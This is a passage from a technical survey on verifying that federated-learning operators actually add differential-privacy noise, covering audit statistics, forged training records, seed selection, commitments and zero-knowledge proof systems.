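In realistic federated tasks, the measured epsilon per round was four to five times lower than the theoretical one. For a model trained on photographs of celebrities with a stated epsilon of 50, the measured total epsilon was about 6. Maddock and colleagues see this as evidence that the formal guarantee overstates what a realistic attacker can learn. The gap is a weakness for an auditor looking for missing noise, because an operator whose epsilon per round was several times too high could still pass. With 100 trials, the method also cannot measure a per-round epsilon above 3.89.

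Andrew and colleagues compared their method with CANIFE on a small image model with a calculated epsilon of 34.5. Their method estimated 6.8, while CANIFE's estimates averaged 0.88, below the lower bound of 1.82 that a separate attack had established. They think CANIFE's figure is low partly because it estimates the noise from a lower bound on each round's epsilon, which biases the result downward.

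The spread of CANIFE's scores is more useful for detecting missing noise than the epsilon calculated from them. In a simple test with 64 clients who each held one image, Maddock and colleagues found that the scores had a standard deviation of 0.006 without noise and 0.478 with a noise multiplier of 0.423. An auditor could tell from this difference whether the server had added noise in those trials. However, the operator knows which rounds are trials and could add noise only in those.

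### Why the final model hides a fault in one round

Suppose the operator of the example run skips the noise in round 7 and adds it correctly in the other 99 rounds. The checkpoints before and after round 7 show the fault, because the sum calculated from them has a length of at most 1,000 instead of about 4,220. But it is practically undetectable in the final model, which contains the noise from the other rounds.

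The noise accumulated over 100 correct rounds is ten times as large as one round's, so the effective noise multiplier for a canary that took part once is 42.2. Leaving out the noise in round 7 lowers this only to 42.0. In either case, the canaries' average cosine would be 0.024 standard deviations above zero, but using 1,000 canaries gives a measurement accurate only to within about 0.03. The auditor could not confirm that the canaries had taken part or detect that 1% of the noise variance was missing. The size test also fails, because the sum of the true updates may be longer than the accumulated noise.

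This calculation follows a formula from *The Last Iterate Advantage* (Steinke, Nasr and colleagues, 2024). They assume that each client's update does not depend on the current model, so the final model is a sum of updates and noise. They tested the formula by training 1,024 image models, half of them with a canary. Attacks on the final models found less leakage than the formula predicts, although they also constructed artificial cases where leakage exceeded the prediction.

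An audit of only the final model can miss a complete absence of noise. When Andrew and colleagues trained their word-prediction model with clipping but no noise, they estimated epsilon at 45,800 using the model's change in every round, but at 4.6 using only the final model. An auditor checking a promised epsilon of 10 with the second estimate would not have detected the missing noise.

If only round 7 lacks noise, a client who took part only in that round is still well protected from outsiders who see just the final model. Under the same assumption, the client's epsilon against them is about 0.09, better than the promised 1. The client has no such protection from the operator or anyone else with the checkpoints before and after round 7. Clients receive the current model in every round, so two colluding devices, one in round 7 and one in round 8, would have both checkpoints. The promise covered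 attackers who see every checkpoint, so the operator has broken it.

The accumulated noise protects clients less when they take part repeatedly, because their contributions accumulate too. For a client who joins all 100 rounds, the effective multiplier is 0.422, the same as against an attacker with every checkpoint. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) confirmed this experimentally in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*. When they inserted an artificial gradient at every training step, their attack on the final model reached the theoretical limit on what an attacker who sees every step can learn. When they inserted it at every fifth or twenty-fifth step, the attack fell short of that limit.

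Protection for one-time participants also depends on later training not preserving traces of their data. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (2018) proves that in convex problems, where the loss is bowl-shaped, the final model protects early participants better than late ones. The last participant gets roughly the usual guarantee, so without noise in the last round, that participant would have no guarantee.

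Neural networks are not convex, and Cebere and colleagues constructed a non-convex case in which the trace of the first client's contribution survives. If the first step leaves the model above a certain threshold, all later updates push it further up; otherwise they push it down. The first client's contribution makes the upward path more likely, so later updates amplify its trace instead of hiding it under noise. When each step uses many records relative to the amount of noise, the final model reveals as much as all the checkpoints together. *It's Our Loss* (2024) reaches the same conclusion with a different construction, which stores information about every intermediate model in the final one.

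With 1,000 clients a round and a multiplier of 4.22, the example run is probably in the range where this could happen. Cebere and colleagues think it unlikely that a real record could steer later training so effectively. It is therefore reasonable to expect an effective multiplier of 42 in ordinary training, but it is not guaranteed.

### Poisoning clients that skip their noise

Missing noise can also help a server identify clients that are trying to sabotage the model. In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied malicious clients that plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer when the input contains a certain pattern. Every honest client added noise to its update, and the server could inspect each update individually. In the first comparison, a fifth of the clients were malicious, and the researchers tested six published methods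 for filtering out suspicious updates.

Skipping the noise made the malicious clients' attack much stronger, with a success rate close to 100% when the server used no filter. But their updates were also easier to recognise, and two filters, DeepSight and Flame, removed most of them while keeping most honest ones. When the malicious clients added noise as the honest clients did, the attack was weaker, but the filters could no longer reliably distinguish their updates from honest ones.

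Two other filters, Krum and FreqFed, kept the noise-free malicious updates and discarded honest ones. Krum rejects the updates farthest from the rest, and noise pushes honest updates apart. With full local noise in the example run, two honest updates would be about 5,970 apart. A noise-free update would be about 4,220 from an honest one and at most 2 from another noise-free one, so Krum would treat the honest updates as the outliers.

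The size test avoids this mistake because it compares each update with the promised noise instead of with other updates. It rejects a client that skips its noise, but a small malicious change covered by correct noise still passes. Xiang and colleagues therefore add a second filter. The server computes its own update from public examples, as few as two per class, and favours clients whose updates point in a similar direction. They report that the combination still works when up to 90% of clients are malicious.

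## What a training record must contain

A training record supplies the length of the true sum and the origin of the noise values, which updates and checkpoints do not provide. In every round, the operator and the clients save enough data for a checker, such as a regulator, to recompute the steps that matter for privacy.

For ordinary training, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) lists the settings, the random seed, the loss function, the training batches in order and a series of checkpoints. Private federated training needs a different list, because the clients keep the data and the seed must stay secret. It must also cover the ways a trainer might weaken DP-SGD. Besides loose clipping and faulty noise, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) names batches larger than declared and privacy steps applied only some of the time.

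| Item saved in each round | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|
| Program and settings | Wrong clip norm, noise multiplier or learning rate; coding errors |
| Cohort (the clients selected) and their registrations | Sybil clients, hand-picked groups |
| Signed client commitments | Updates that the operator invented, replaced or left out |
| Clipped sum | Missing or wrongly scaled noise, once the checker subtracts the sum |
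| Committed randomness | Noise values chosen to suit the operator |
| Model before and after the round | Noise that the program drew but never applied |
| Privacy-budget state (participation counts, epsilon spent and, for DP-FTRL, earlier noise) | Clients used too often, repeated rounds, lost noise state |

The noise should hide the clipped sum, so the record needs a public part and a sealed part. The public part holds the settings, commitments and signatures. The sealed part holds the sums and seeds, encrypted so only the checker can read them, and both sides should delete it after the check. In the example run, each sum takes about 4 megabytes, or 400 megabytes for all 100 rounds. Storing the 100,000 individual updates would take about 400 gigabytes and expose every client, so the record holds only commitments to them.

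### Commitments and hash chains

To commit to a value, its owner combines it with a secret random number, computes a short code from the two and publishes the code. Biswas and Cormode (2023), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, require the commitment to be hiding, meaning that the code reveals nothing about the value, and binding, meaning that the owner cannot find a different value that fits the same code. Hiding depends on the random number, because without it anyone could guess a likely value, compute its code and compare that with the published one.

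A hash chain fixes the order and content of a series of records. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short code, and each new code in the chain depends on the new record and the previous code. A toy version multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the new record and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. Starting from 0, the records 12, 30 and 5 give the codes 12, 17 and 27. If the operator later changes the first record to 13, the codes become 13, 24 and 76, and anyone who saved the last code can detect the change. In this toy version, the operator could easily hide the change by also changing the third record to 53, which brings the last code back to 27, but real hash functions make such repairs infeasible.

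Someone other than the operator must also hold the latest code. The operator could send the code to clients with each new model or post it on a public list that nobody can edit.

A Merkle tree hashes all the commitments in a round in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one code remains. With 1,000 clients, a client needs only ten codes to confirm that the tree includes its commitment. The client's signature should also cover the run and the round number. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) requires this so that nobody can reuse a commitment from an earlier round. Its protocol also closes each round at a deadline, which fixes the set of inputs that the operator must include.

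In their system, adding the clients' commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the clients' updates, so a checker can confirm the recorded clipped sum without seeing any single update. The checker still needs evidence that each client clipped its update before committing to it.

Hash chains are practical even for large models. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records every training step in a signed chain. Each entry links the training data to compact fingerprints of the model and the optimizer's state before and after the step. The system also reruns randomly chosen steps. For a language model with two billion parameters, this lengthened training by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory. The fast version depends on a deliberately obscured program on the trainer's own machine, and assumes the trainer cannot copy or alter that program.

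### The recomputation test

With the sealed part open, the checker can isolate the noise in each round of the example run:

1. Confirm that the clipped sum matches the clients' commitments.
2. Subtract the model before the round from the model after it, allowing for any learning rate or momentum.
3. Subtract the clipped average, which is the clipped sum divided by 1,000. The remainder is the noise divided by 1,000.
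4. Test whether the entries of the remainder follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.00422. The whole remainder should have a length of about 4.22.
5. Compute the cosine between the remainders of every two rounds. Independent noise almost never gives a cosine further than 0.005 from zero in any of the 4,950 pairs.

Knowing the clipped sum makes the test much more sensitive, because subtracting it from the noisy sum isolates the noise. If 60 clients omit their noise shares, the remaining noise vector is 3% shorter, a drop of more than 40 times its ordinary variation. The test also works for small models, where measuring the length of the noisy sum alone can fail.

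| Fault | What the checker sees |
|---|---|
| No noise in round 7 | A remainder of zero |
| Noise multiplier of 1.54 | Remainders with a length of 1.54 |
| One missing noise share in every round | Remainders 0.05% too short on average, seven times the ordinary variation of that average |
| The same noise in two rounds | A cosine of 1 |
| Noise adjusted to cancel out over the 100 rounds | Cosines of about −0.01, ten times their usual size |
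| Noise from a seed that the operator has kept | Nothing unusual |
| Noise selected to be almost zero in the direction of one client's update | Nothing unusual |

For DP-FTRL, the checker has to undo the correlation between rounds before it can test the noise draws for independence. In the simple form with λ = 0.9, it recovers each round's fresh draw by adding 0.9 times the previous round's fresh draw to the current round's noise.

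An honest operator can also install a library with a fault that leaves no statistical trace. In *VDDP*, Sun and He recount their 2026 finding that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a differential-privacy library. The backdoor can increase the privacy loss by any amount, yet no outsider with realistic computing power can distinguish the library's output from correct output. A checker therefore needs to know how the program produced the noise as well as what the noise looks like.

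### Why the record must be made during the run

An operator who writes the record afterwards can invent one that passes the test. Suppose the operator of the example run added no noise, and only the final model survives outside its control. It could proceed as follows:

1. Draw 100 correct noise vectors and add them up. Measured on the sums, the total has a length of about 42,200.
2. Subtract one hundredth of this total from each round's true clipped sum. The subtracted part has a length of about 422.
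3. Compute a false series of checkpoints from the altered sums and the new noise.

Over 100 rounds, the subtractions cancel the noise, so the false series ends at exactly the noise-free model. The remainders pass every test because they are real Gaussian noise. The altered sums also stay within the permitted length of 1,000, as long as the true sums were shorter than about 900. A very careful checker might notice that the altered sums are negatively correlated with noise from later rounds, which no client could have known. Commitments are a simpler check, because the altered sums would not match what the clients committed to at the time. A single client that saved the model it received could also expose the false checkpoints.

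Most research on forged records concerns proof of learning, in which a trainer shows its record to prove that it trained a model. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) distinguishes forgeries that describe a different but valid training run from those that contain invalid steps and still pass verification. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes the first kind, in which another sequence of training batches leads to the same final model, so the record no longer establishes which data trained the model. A forger can also invent the checkpoints first and then find data and algorithms to fit them, as *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) explains.

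Security claims from proof-of-learning research do not transfer directly to privacy. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) notes that the original definition counts a forgery only if it takes less computation than honest training. An operator hiding missing noise has already trained its model and may be willing to use more computation than that.

The order of events matters in other kinds of certification too. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examines earlier schemes for proving properties of a model. Most either do not specify when the prover first sees the audit data or assume that the prover's model or training data can be trusted. A dishonest prover who sees the audit data in advance can prepare a model or training set to suit it.

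An operator can commit to invented data during the run, so a timely commitment does not prove that a record is true. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small models. Its faked records came from runs that trained only part of the way, with the rest filled in using slightly altered statistics from the last genuine stretch. Three anomaly detectors were little better than chance at telling these records from honest ones. Rerunning ten randomly chosen segments worked much better. Between 31% and 49% of the faked records passed this check when 10% of the run was invented, but only 2% to 4% passed at 30% and none at 50%.

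These results roughly match a formula. If a share s of the segments is false and the checker reruns k of them, the chance of missing every false one is at most (1 − s)^k. Spot checks are therefore likely to miss a rare fault. Checking ten of the example run's 100 rounds would catch missing noise in round 7 only 10% of the time. The subtraction test takes little enough computation to run on every round, so a checker should save spot checks for rerunning training, which takes much more.

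Nguyen and colleagues point out two further weaknesses. If the checker announces its choices during the run and the operator knows how many there will be, the operator can cheat after the last one without being caught. If nobody checks that each segment starts where the previous one ended, the operator can submit genuine segments from one run and the final model from another.

### Who chooses the seed

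A checker who has the seed can regenerate the noise and compare it with the remainder, but a public seed would let anyone remove the noise.

If the operator chooses a secret seed freely, it can try many and keep the one it likes best. If the program releases a single number with noise of standard deviation 4.22, the operator can expect to find a seed among 1,000 whose noise is within about 0.005 of zero. With a million parameters, even the best of a billion seeds would reduce the overall length of the noise vector by less than half a percent. However, about one seed in 1,000 still gives noise within 0.005 of zero in the direction of a particular client's update. An attacker who knew the other updates could then tell almost with certainty whether that client took part.

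The remedy is to compute the seed from two shares. In a toy example, the possible seeds are the digits 0 to 9, and seed 0 gives the least noise.

1. The operator picks a secret share, 7, and publishes a commitment to it.
2. The auditor then picks a random share, 5, and announces it.
3. The seed is the last digit of 7 + 5, which is 2, and the program generates the noise from it.

The operator gets seed 0 only if the auditor picks 3, which has a one-in-ten chance. If the auditor had announced 5 first, the operator could have chosen 5 and guaranteed seed 0. Every seed remains equally likely to the auditor, who does not know the operator's 7. *VDDP* uses the same construction with very large numbers. In Biswas and Cormode's scheme, the operator commits to a secret bit and a public coin toss decides whether to flip it. The noise is the sum of many such bits.

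If an auditor secretly told the operator its share of the randomness in advance, the operator could again choose the result freely. Biswas and Cormode therefore have several parties generate the public randomness. Each party commits to a random number, then they all reveal their numbers, and the total is random as long as at least one party is honest.

Clients should commit to their updates before the auditor announces its share. Otherwise, Sybil clients could shape their updates to cancel part of the noise. The chain must also record every abandoned round, because an operator who could quietly restart a round 1,000 times would again have 1,000 seeds to choose from.

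When several parties add noise, each needs its own pair of shares. In *VDDP*, the verifier draws a separate share for every server so that two servers cannot arrange for their noise to cancel. In the local-noise protocol from *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026), each client proves that it knows the random share it committed to before it receives the server's share.

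Joint randomness prevents the operator from choosing the noise, but the operator still knows the seed and can keep it or give it to someone else. It could pick 0 as its "secret" share every time, so that anyone it told could work out the noise from the auditor's public share. A checker who opens the commitments would notice a run of zeros, but not a random-looking sequence that the operator had agreed on with an accomplice. Preventing this would require generating the noise where the operator cannot read it, for example inside trusted hardware.

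Others must also be able to verify that the cohort was chosen at random. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes how a trainer who controls the sampling can assemble batches that imitate a desired update. It has a verifiable random function make the selections instead, which look random and come with a proof that the trainer did not pick them.

### Rounding and rerun client training

Two computers can get slightly different results from the same training step because they round numbers and order additions differently, so a checker cannot always demand an exact match. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) divides the difference by the distance the model moved during the segment and accepts small values. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, correct runs of an image network varied so much that the permitted error was sometimes as high as 0.84. One segment passed although the cheat had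 computed only 35 of its 50 steps.

Ge and colleagues warn that a dishonest trainer can exploit whatever tolerance the checker allows. In the example run, a tolerance of 0.001 per entry of the sum allows an error vector of length 1 across a million entries, the same length as a whole client update, even though 0.001 is tiny next to the noise of 4.22. If one client's update were spread evenly across the entries, the operator could count it twice without detection and raise that client's epsilon from 1 to about 2.1.

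If the server uses whole-number arithmetic, as secure aggregation already does, a checker can require exact agreement on the sum and the noise. The checker then needs to allow a tolerance only for the clients' own training.

That training is also the hardest part to recheck, because it uses private data. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OPFL*, rerun it inside secure multi-party computation, in which several computers work on random-looking pieces of the data and none of them sees the whole. Their method has four steps:

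1. Before training, the checkers run 100 honest steps both on an ordinary graphics processor and in the secure computation. They record how much the gradients differ, using 21 percentiles of the differences and the largest single one. The highest values, multiplied by a safety factor, become the error boundary.
2. Each client commits to its training data before the run and to its gradient in every round.
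3. After the gradient commitments, a random draw selects some clients and rounds for checking.
4. A committee checks every gradient against its commitment and reruns the selected ones. A client whose gradient falls outside the boundary loses a deposit, and the server leaves its contribution out.

Su and colleagues tried the method on three models with between 431,000 and 600 million parameters. It rejected all the successful attacks, including one designed with full knowledge of the boundary, and rejected no honest steps. But when the texts were longer than in calibration, the boundary wrongly rejected 32% of honest steps with 20 calibration steps and 4% with 50.

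Rerunning only a random sample of the training saves most of the computing time. For a small model with five clients and 1,000 rounds, Su and colleagues estimate 1,920 seconds to rerun everything and about 19 seconds to rerun 1%, not counting communication. With 1% rerun, a client that skips its training in 100 rounds has a 63% chance of being caught at least once. In the example run, where each client takes part only once, the chance would be 1%.

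In OPFL, a committee reruns a client's training to check its gradients, but it does not check the noise. If each client added a share of the noise, OPFL would reject honest clients, because the noise would be much larger than the update. Each share has a standard deviation of 0.13 per entry, while a full-length update spread evenly over a million parameters has entries of 0.001. Each client would have to commit to a separate noise seed so that the committee could add the same noise in the rerun.

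### Why a correct average does not prove noise

Many systems for verifiable federated learning prove that the server averaged the updates correctly. This does not prove that noise was added, and it can even contradict that claim.

In Lesaignoux and colleagues' system, clients publish commitments to their updates on a list that nobody can edit. The server compares each update with the average, drops those that point in a very different direction and averages the rest. It then proves that it followed these rules for every valid submission, without revealing the updates or which ones it dropped. This prevents the server from inventing, replacing or secretly leaving out a client's update.

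The proof has no step for adding noise and requires each entry of the published average to equal the true average except for rounding. An operator who added the promised noise would therefore fail the check, and one who left it out would pass. For 1,000 clients and about a million parameters, Lesaignoux and colleagues calculate that the system can keep 24 binary digits after the point, which allows a rounding error of about 0.00000003. The promised noise in the example run changes each entry of the average by about 0.004, roughly 140,000 times as much.

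*PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar guarantee using several servers that work on encrypted updates. If at least one server is honest, clients can verify the average and the rules for filtering out harmful updates. This guarantee doesn't cover whether anyone added noise either.

Such a system could treat the noise as one more committed input. The clients' commitments plus the noise commitment would then have to match the published noisy sum. The checker would also need evidence that the committed noise came from the jointly chosen seed, which could be either the seed itself, opened to the checker in confidence, or a zero-knowledge proof that keeps the seed secret.

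## Cryptographic proofs that the noise was added

To test a training record, a checker has to see the clipped sums and often the noise seeds, and anyone who copies these can undo the privacy protection. With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator keeps them secret and proves only that it used them correctly.

### What the proof states

For one round of the example run with central noise, the operator would prove that it knows 1,000 updates u₁ to u₁₀₀₀ and a seed s such that:

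- the updates match the clients' commitments
- each update has a length of at most 1
- the seed combines the random shares that the operator and the auditor chose
- the new model equals the old model plus (u₁ + … + u₁₀₀₀ + 4.22 · G(s)) / 1,000

Here G(s) is the list of a million standard Gaussian values that the agreed program computes from the seed. The settings and commitments are public. The models can be public too, or the operator can publish only commitments to them. Under secure aggregation the operator never sees individual updates, so each client would have to prove the length of its own.

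The operator has to prove that it knows the particular values behind the commitments and that they produced the published model, not just that such values exist. *VDDP* points out that a random mechanism can produce many outputs from the same data, often every possible output. Some combination of data and noise could therefore have produced almost any published model, including one trained without noise.

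The operator also releases the proof, so the privacy guarantee has to cover it. This slightly weakens the guarantee, which then holds only against attackers with realistic computing power, because someone with unlimited computing power might break the cryptography.

### Confidential-DPproof: one proof for the whole run

*Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan et al., 2024) was the first system of this kind for DP-SGD. It involves an auditor and a single organisation, such as a hospital, that holds all the training data.

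1. The organisation announces the epsilon and delta it intends to achieve. It agrees with the auditor on the batch size, clip norm, noise multiplier, learning rate, loss function and number of steps.
2. The organisation commits to its training data.
3. The two parties choose the seed jointly. The auditor signs its share together with the organisation's commitment, so that the proof can later show which seed the program used.
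4. The organisation trains the model. It proves that in every step it selected the batch using the seed, computed and clipped each record's gradient separately, added noise generated from the seed, and updated the model with the result.
5. The auditor checks the proof and calculates epsilon from the agreed settings.

In step 2, the organisation commits to each bit of the data separately. The auditor has one secret key Δ. For each bit x, the organisation holds x and a random tag M, and the auditor holds K = M ⊕ xΔ, where ⊕ gives a 1 wherever two strings differ. Suppose the key is 1011, the tag is 0110 and the bit is 1. The auditor then holds 0110 ⊕ 1011, which is 1101. To pass the bit off as 0, the organisation would have to present the tag 1101, which it can't work out without the key. A guess has a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding here and practically no chance with a key of realistic length.

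Anyone who knows the key can forge tags, so the proof convinces only the auditor who kept the key secret. The 100,000 clients in the example run would have to trust that auditor.

The noise in step 4 comes from the Box–Muller formula, which turns two uniform random numbers u₁ and u₂ between 0 and 1 into two independent Gaussian values:

z₁ = √(−2 ln u₁) · cos(2πu₂) and z₂ = √(−2 ln u₁) · sin(2πu₂).

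If the seed yields 0.5 and 0.1, the formula gives 0.953 and 0.692. Multiplying these by 4.22 gives noise values of 4.02 and 2.92. The proof covers this arithmetic, so the organisation cannot substitute smaller values.

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the system on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. After 225 training steps and about 100 hours, the model classified 91% of test images correctly, with a certified epsilon of 0.55 at a delta of 10⁻⁵. Stopping after 25 hours gave 88% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.28, and stopping after four hours gave 80% at 0.18.

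The private training covered only a small part of the model. A network already trained on public images turned each picture into a list of features, and the organisation trained only a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, on those lists. Shamsabadi and colleagues chose this design because proving the training of a complex model would have required too much computation.

Most of the proving time goes to the gradients. For records with 4,096 features, proving one record's gradient and clipping took about 1.5 seconds, so a batch of 1,000 records would take about 24 minutes. Proving the noise took under five seconds for the whole batch. This is encouraging for federated learning with central noise, where the clients compute the updates and the server has to prove only the sum, the noise and the change to the model.

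### VeriDP: merging a proof from every step

*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) proves each training step separately and merges the proofs as training proceeds. The proof for step 8, for example, shows that step 8 was calculated correctly and that the proof for step 7 passed its check. The proof for step 7 covers step 6 in the same way, so checking the last proof checks the whole run. Each proof also carries forward the commitments to the dataset and the starting model, which prevents the operator from swapping either midway. Anyone can check the final proof, unlike Confidential-DPproof's certificate.

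Methods such as the sumcheck protocol make checking fast by verifying a huge sum without adding it up. Suppose the operator claims that f(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + 1 sums to 11 over the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The operator adds up over y only and sends the result, g(x) = 7x + 2. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 2 + 9 = 11.
2. The checker picks a random x, say 5, and computes g(5) = 37.
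3. The operator sends h(y) = f(5, y) = 15y + 11. The checker confirms that h(0) + h(1) = 11 + 26 = 37.
4. The checker picks a random y, say 4, and confirms that h(4) and f(5, 4) are both 71.

If the true sum were not 11, the operator would have to send a false g in step 1. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a checker who picks x at random from an enormous range will almost always expose the difference. Each variable takes one round, so a sum of about a million terms needs only 20 rounds.

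The table shows the measured costs for 20 batches of 32 images.

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of final proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 101,770 | 53 seconds | 3.2 milliseconds | 3.9 KB |
| Small image network | 421,642 | 3.6 minutes | 2.4 milliseconds | 4.1 KB |
| ResNet-18, a standard image network | 11,173,962 | 86 minutes | 5.0 milliseconds | 4.1 KB |

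At this rate, one pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take ResNet-18 nearly five days. The program used a single processor core, so it could be made faster. The tests did not measure the accuracy of the trained models.

Confidential-DPproof's single proof covers every step and fails if any of them is wrong, so Abdolmaleki and colleagues are mistaken when they argue that it could miss a violation in an intermediate step. VeriDP's advantages over Confidential-DPproof are that a checker can find out which step failed while training is still going on, and needs no more time to check a long run than a short one.

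VeriDP also replaces the auditor's random share with a hash of some details of the step and the operator's commitment to a secret number k. This lets the operator search in private for a convenient seed before it publishes the commitment. Abdolmaleki and colleagues recommend adding a public random value from an outside source, which prevents this search if the value appears only after the operator has published its commitment.

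They also specify a federated version, in which each client proves its own training steps and the server accepts only updates with valid proofs. The seed formula in this version leaves out k, so its only inputs are the run's identifier, the round, the step and the dataset commitment, which are all public. Taken literally, the formula would let anyone compute the seed and subtract the noise, so a developer would have to put k back in. The noise in this version protects single records rather than whole clients.

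### Verifiable counting and its limits

When several parties contribute data or noise, a checker must be able to combine their commitments. Biswas and Cormode do this for counting, where each client answers 0 or 1 and the published total includes noise made of many random bits.

Their commitments have the form g^x · h^r, where x is the committed value and r is a random number. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values. In a toy version with g = 2, h = 3 and arithmetic modulo 23, a commitment to 1 with random number 2 is 18, and a commitment to 0 with random number 3 is 4. Their product is 72, which reduces to 3, the same as a commitment to 1 with random number 5.

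In the full scheme, the clients prove that their answers are 0 or 1, and the server proves the same about its secret noise bits. Public coin tosses determine which noise bits must be flipped. The server can't skip a required flip, because anyone can turn the commitment to a bit v into a commitment to 1 − v without knowing v. The server then publishes the noisy total and the total of the random numbers. A verifier multiplies all the commitments and compares the product with a commitment to the published total.

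For a count across a million clients with 262,144 noise bits, an eight-core computer took 6.6 seconds to prove that the noise bits were valid, 6.7 seconds to check the proof and 5 seconds to generate the public coins.

Model training needs far more noise bits. In the example run, a full-length update spread evenly over a million parameters has entries of 0.001, which would become zeros if rounded to whole numbers. Multiplying everything by 1,000 first avoids this, but the noise then needs a standard deviation of 4,220, which takes a sum of about 71 million random bits. At the measured speed, proving them would take about 30 minutes per entry, and each round has a million entries.

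Biswas and Cormode also prove that if the operator and the checker both had unlimited computing power, no protocol of this type with a fixed number of rounds could both stop the operator from cheating and hide the noise from the checker. The proof uses an earlier result that two such parties cannot toss a fair coin together. A commitment is a simple example of the same conflict. An unlimited checker can find the committed value by trying every possibility, unless several values fit the commitment, in which case an unlimited operator can find a second one and switch to it.

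A scheme can still be secure against one side with unlimited computing power. The commitments in Biswas and Cormode's scheme hide their values perfectly, but they bind the operator only as long as the discrete logarithm problem stays hard. Someone with a large quantum computer could solve that problem and forge new proofs, but could not read the noise bits from old commitments.

### Servers whose noise cancels

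Clients who don't trust one server with their data can split it among several. Biswas and Cormode's scheme also allows this, and *VDDP* develops the idea into a general framework for any number of clients and servers, with an outside checker. Neither assumes that most servers are honest, so each server has to add enough noise to protect the clients even if the others reveal theirs. With three servers, the standard deviation of the total noise is 73% larger than with one.

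Separate proofs from each server are not enough, because two servers can agree to add r and −r. The correct bell curve is symmetric around zero, so both values fit it, but they cancel and leave no noise from either server in the published total.

In *VDDP*, the checker adds a separate random share to each server's seed, so two seeds that would have produced opposite noise produce unrelated noise instead. Each server has to prove that it used the altered seed. The servers still know their own noise, which is another reason every server has to add the full amount.

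The checker also has to decide whose data to count when some parties cheat. It excludes any client that submits invalid data. In one of the paper's schemes, it also excludes an honest client if any server handling that client's data fails its check, because part of the data is then missing.

*VDDP* generates random bits with a method that takes little computation to prove. Bit number j is 1 if the seed plus j is a perfect square modulo a large prime. For example, the nonzero squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4, so a seed of 3 gives the numbers 3, 4, 5 and 6, and therefore the bits 0, 1, 0 and 0. To prove that 4 is a square, the server shows that it knows the root 2. To prove that 3 is not a square, it multiplies 3 by an agreed non-square, such as 3 itself, and shows that it knows a root of the result. Checking each bit then takes one multiplication.

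Partly for this reason, proofs in *VDDP* are 50 to about four million times as fast as in Biswas and Cormode's scheme, with the largest gains at small epsilons. But *VDDP* uses a whole-number version of Laplace noise, which suits counts better than large models because its size depends on the sum of the absolute changes to all entries. For an update of length 1 with a million entries, that sum can reach 1,000, so an epsilon of 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 1,414 per entry, compared with 4.22 for Gaussian noise.

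A federated server's work is closer to averaging than to counting. Shamsabadi and colleagues cite a 2022 protocol by Sabater, Bellet and Ramon that uses zero-knowledge proofs to verify differentially private averages without a central server. The protocol does not verify the clients' training.

### Clients that prove their noise and then drop out

With local noise, each client can prove that it randomised its own report correctly. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* studies how a dishonest client can still cheat. A client that sees its report before sending it can send it if the result suits it and otherwise pretend to have lost its connection. The reports that arrive are then biased as a group, even though each has a valid proof.

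An earlier protocol, Verity, prevents this by having the client compute its report in encrypted form, so the client cannot read it. In the reported test, where each client had a single yes-or-no answer, the client's and the server's computations each took more than 20 minutes.

The 2026 paper lets clients see their reports and calculates how much harm they can do by selectively dropping out. Each client commits to its data and its random share before the server sends its own random share, so the client can withhold its report but cannot keep generating new ones until it likes the result. The estimated delay was under half a second per client.

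Whether the proofs protect the result depends on how clients encode their answers. The paper studies surveys in which each client holds one of k categories. For three of the four encodings, including Google's RAPPOR, attackers who can only drop out cause about √k times less error than attackers who can send anything. With 10,000 categories, that is about 100 times less. For the fourth encoding, HST, the proofs don't change how fast the error grows, because sending arbitrary reports does no more harm than dropping out.

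With local noise, selective dropout distorts the result but doesn't expose anyone's data. When each client adds only a share of the noise, selective dropout can also weaken privacy. Suppose the clients are estimating a single number, and some of them drop out unless their noise share is within one standard deviation of zero. The shares those clients send have only 29% of the proper variance, even though every proof is valid. An operator who calculates epsilon from the number of valid reports would therefore understate it. The safe calculation treats the shares of all potentially dishonest clients as missing.

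### One person, three identities

The main objection to these proofs is that an organisation can manipulate its dataset before committing to it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes a privacy attack in which the organisation first copies a person's record several times. It then trains exactly as promised and gets a valid certificate from Confidential-DPproof, but the noise is only enough to hide one copy of the record.

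In the example run, one person's data might enter the same round under three client identities. Removing that person would remove three identical updates and could change the sum by 3. The person's noise multiplier is therefore 4.22/3, or 1.41, and epsilon rises from 1 to about 3.3. If the three identities took part in different rounds, epsilon would rise to about 1.8. A person can have several identities without bad intent, for example when someone owns two phones and a tablet, or when three hospitals treat the same patient.

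The paper tested its attacks on accuracy and fairness certificates but did not test the privacy attack, which hardly needs an experiment because it follows directly from the definition of sensitivity. The privacy certificate remains correct for the committed records, but its guarantee does not hold for people.

For accuracy and fairness, the paper proposes testing the committed model on fresh data that the organisation has not seen. This does not help with privacy, because the organisation chooses the training data. For privacy, the paper suggests authenticating the source of each record. Each person would sign their record with their own key, and the proof would show that no two records carry the same person's signature. The organisation could then no longer add copies by itself.

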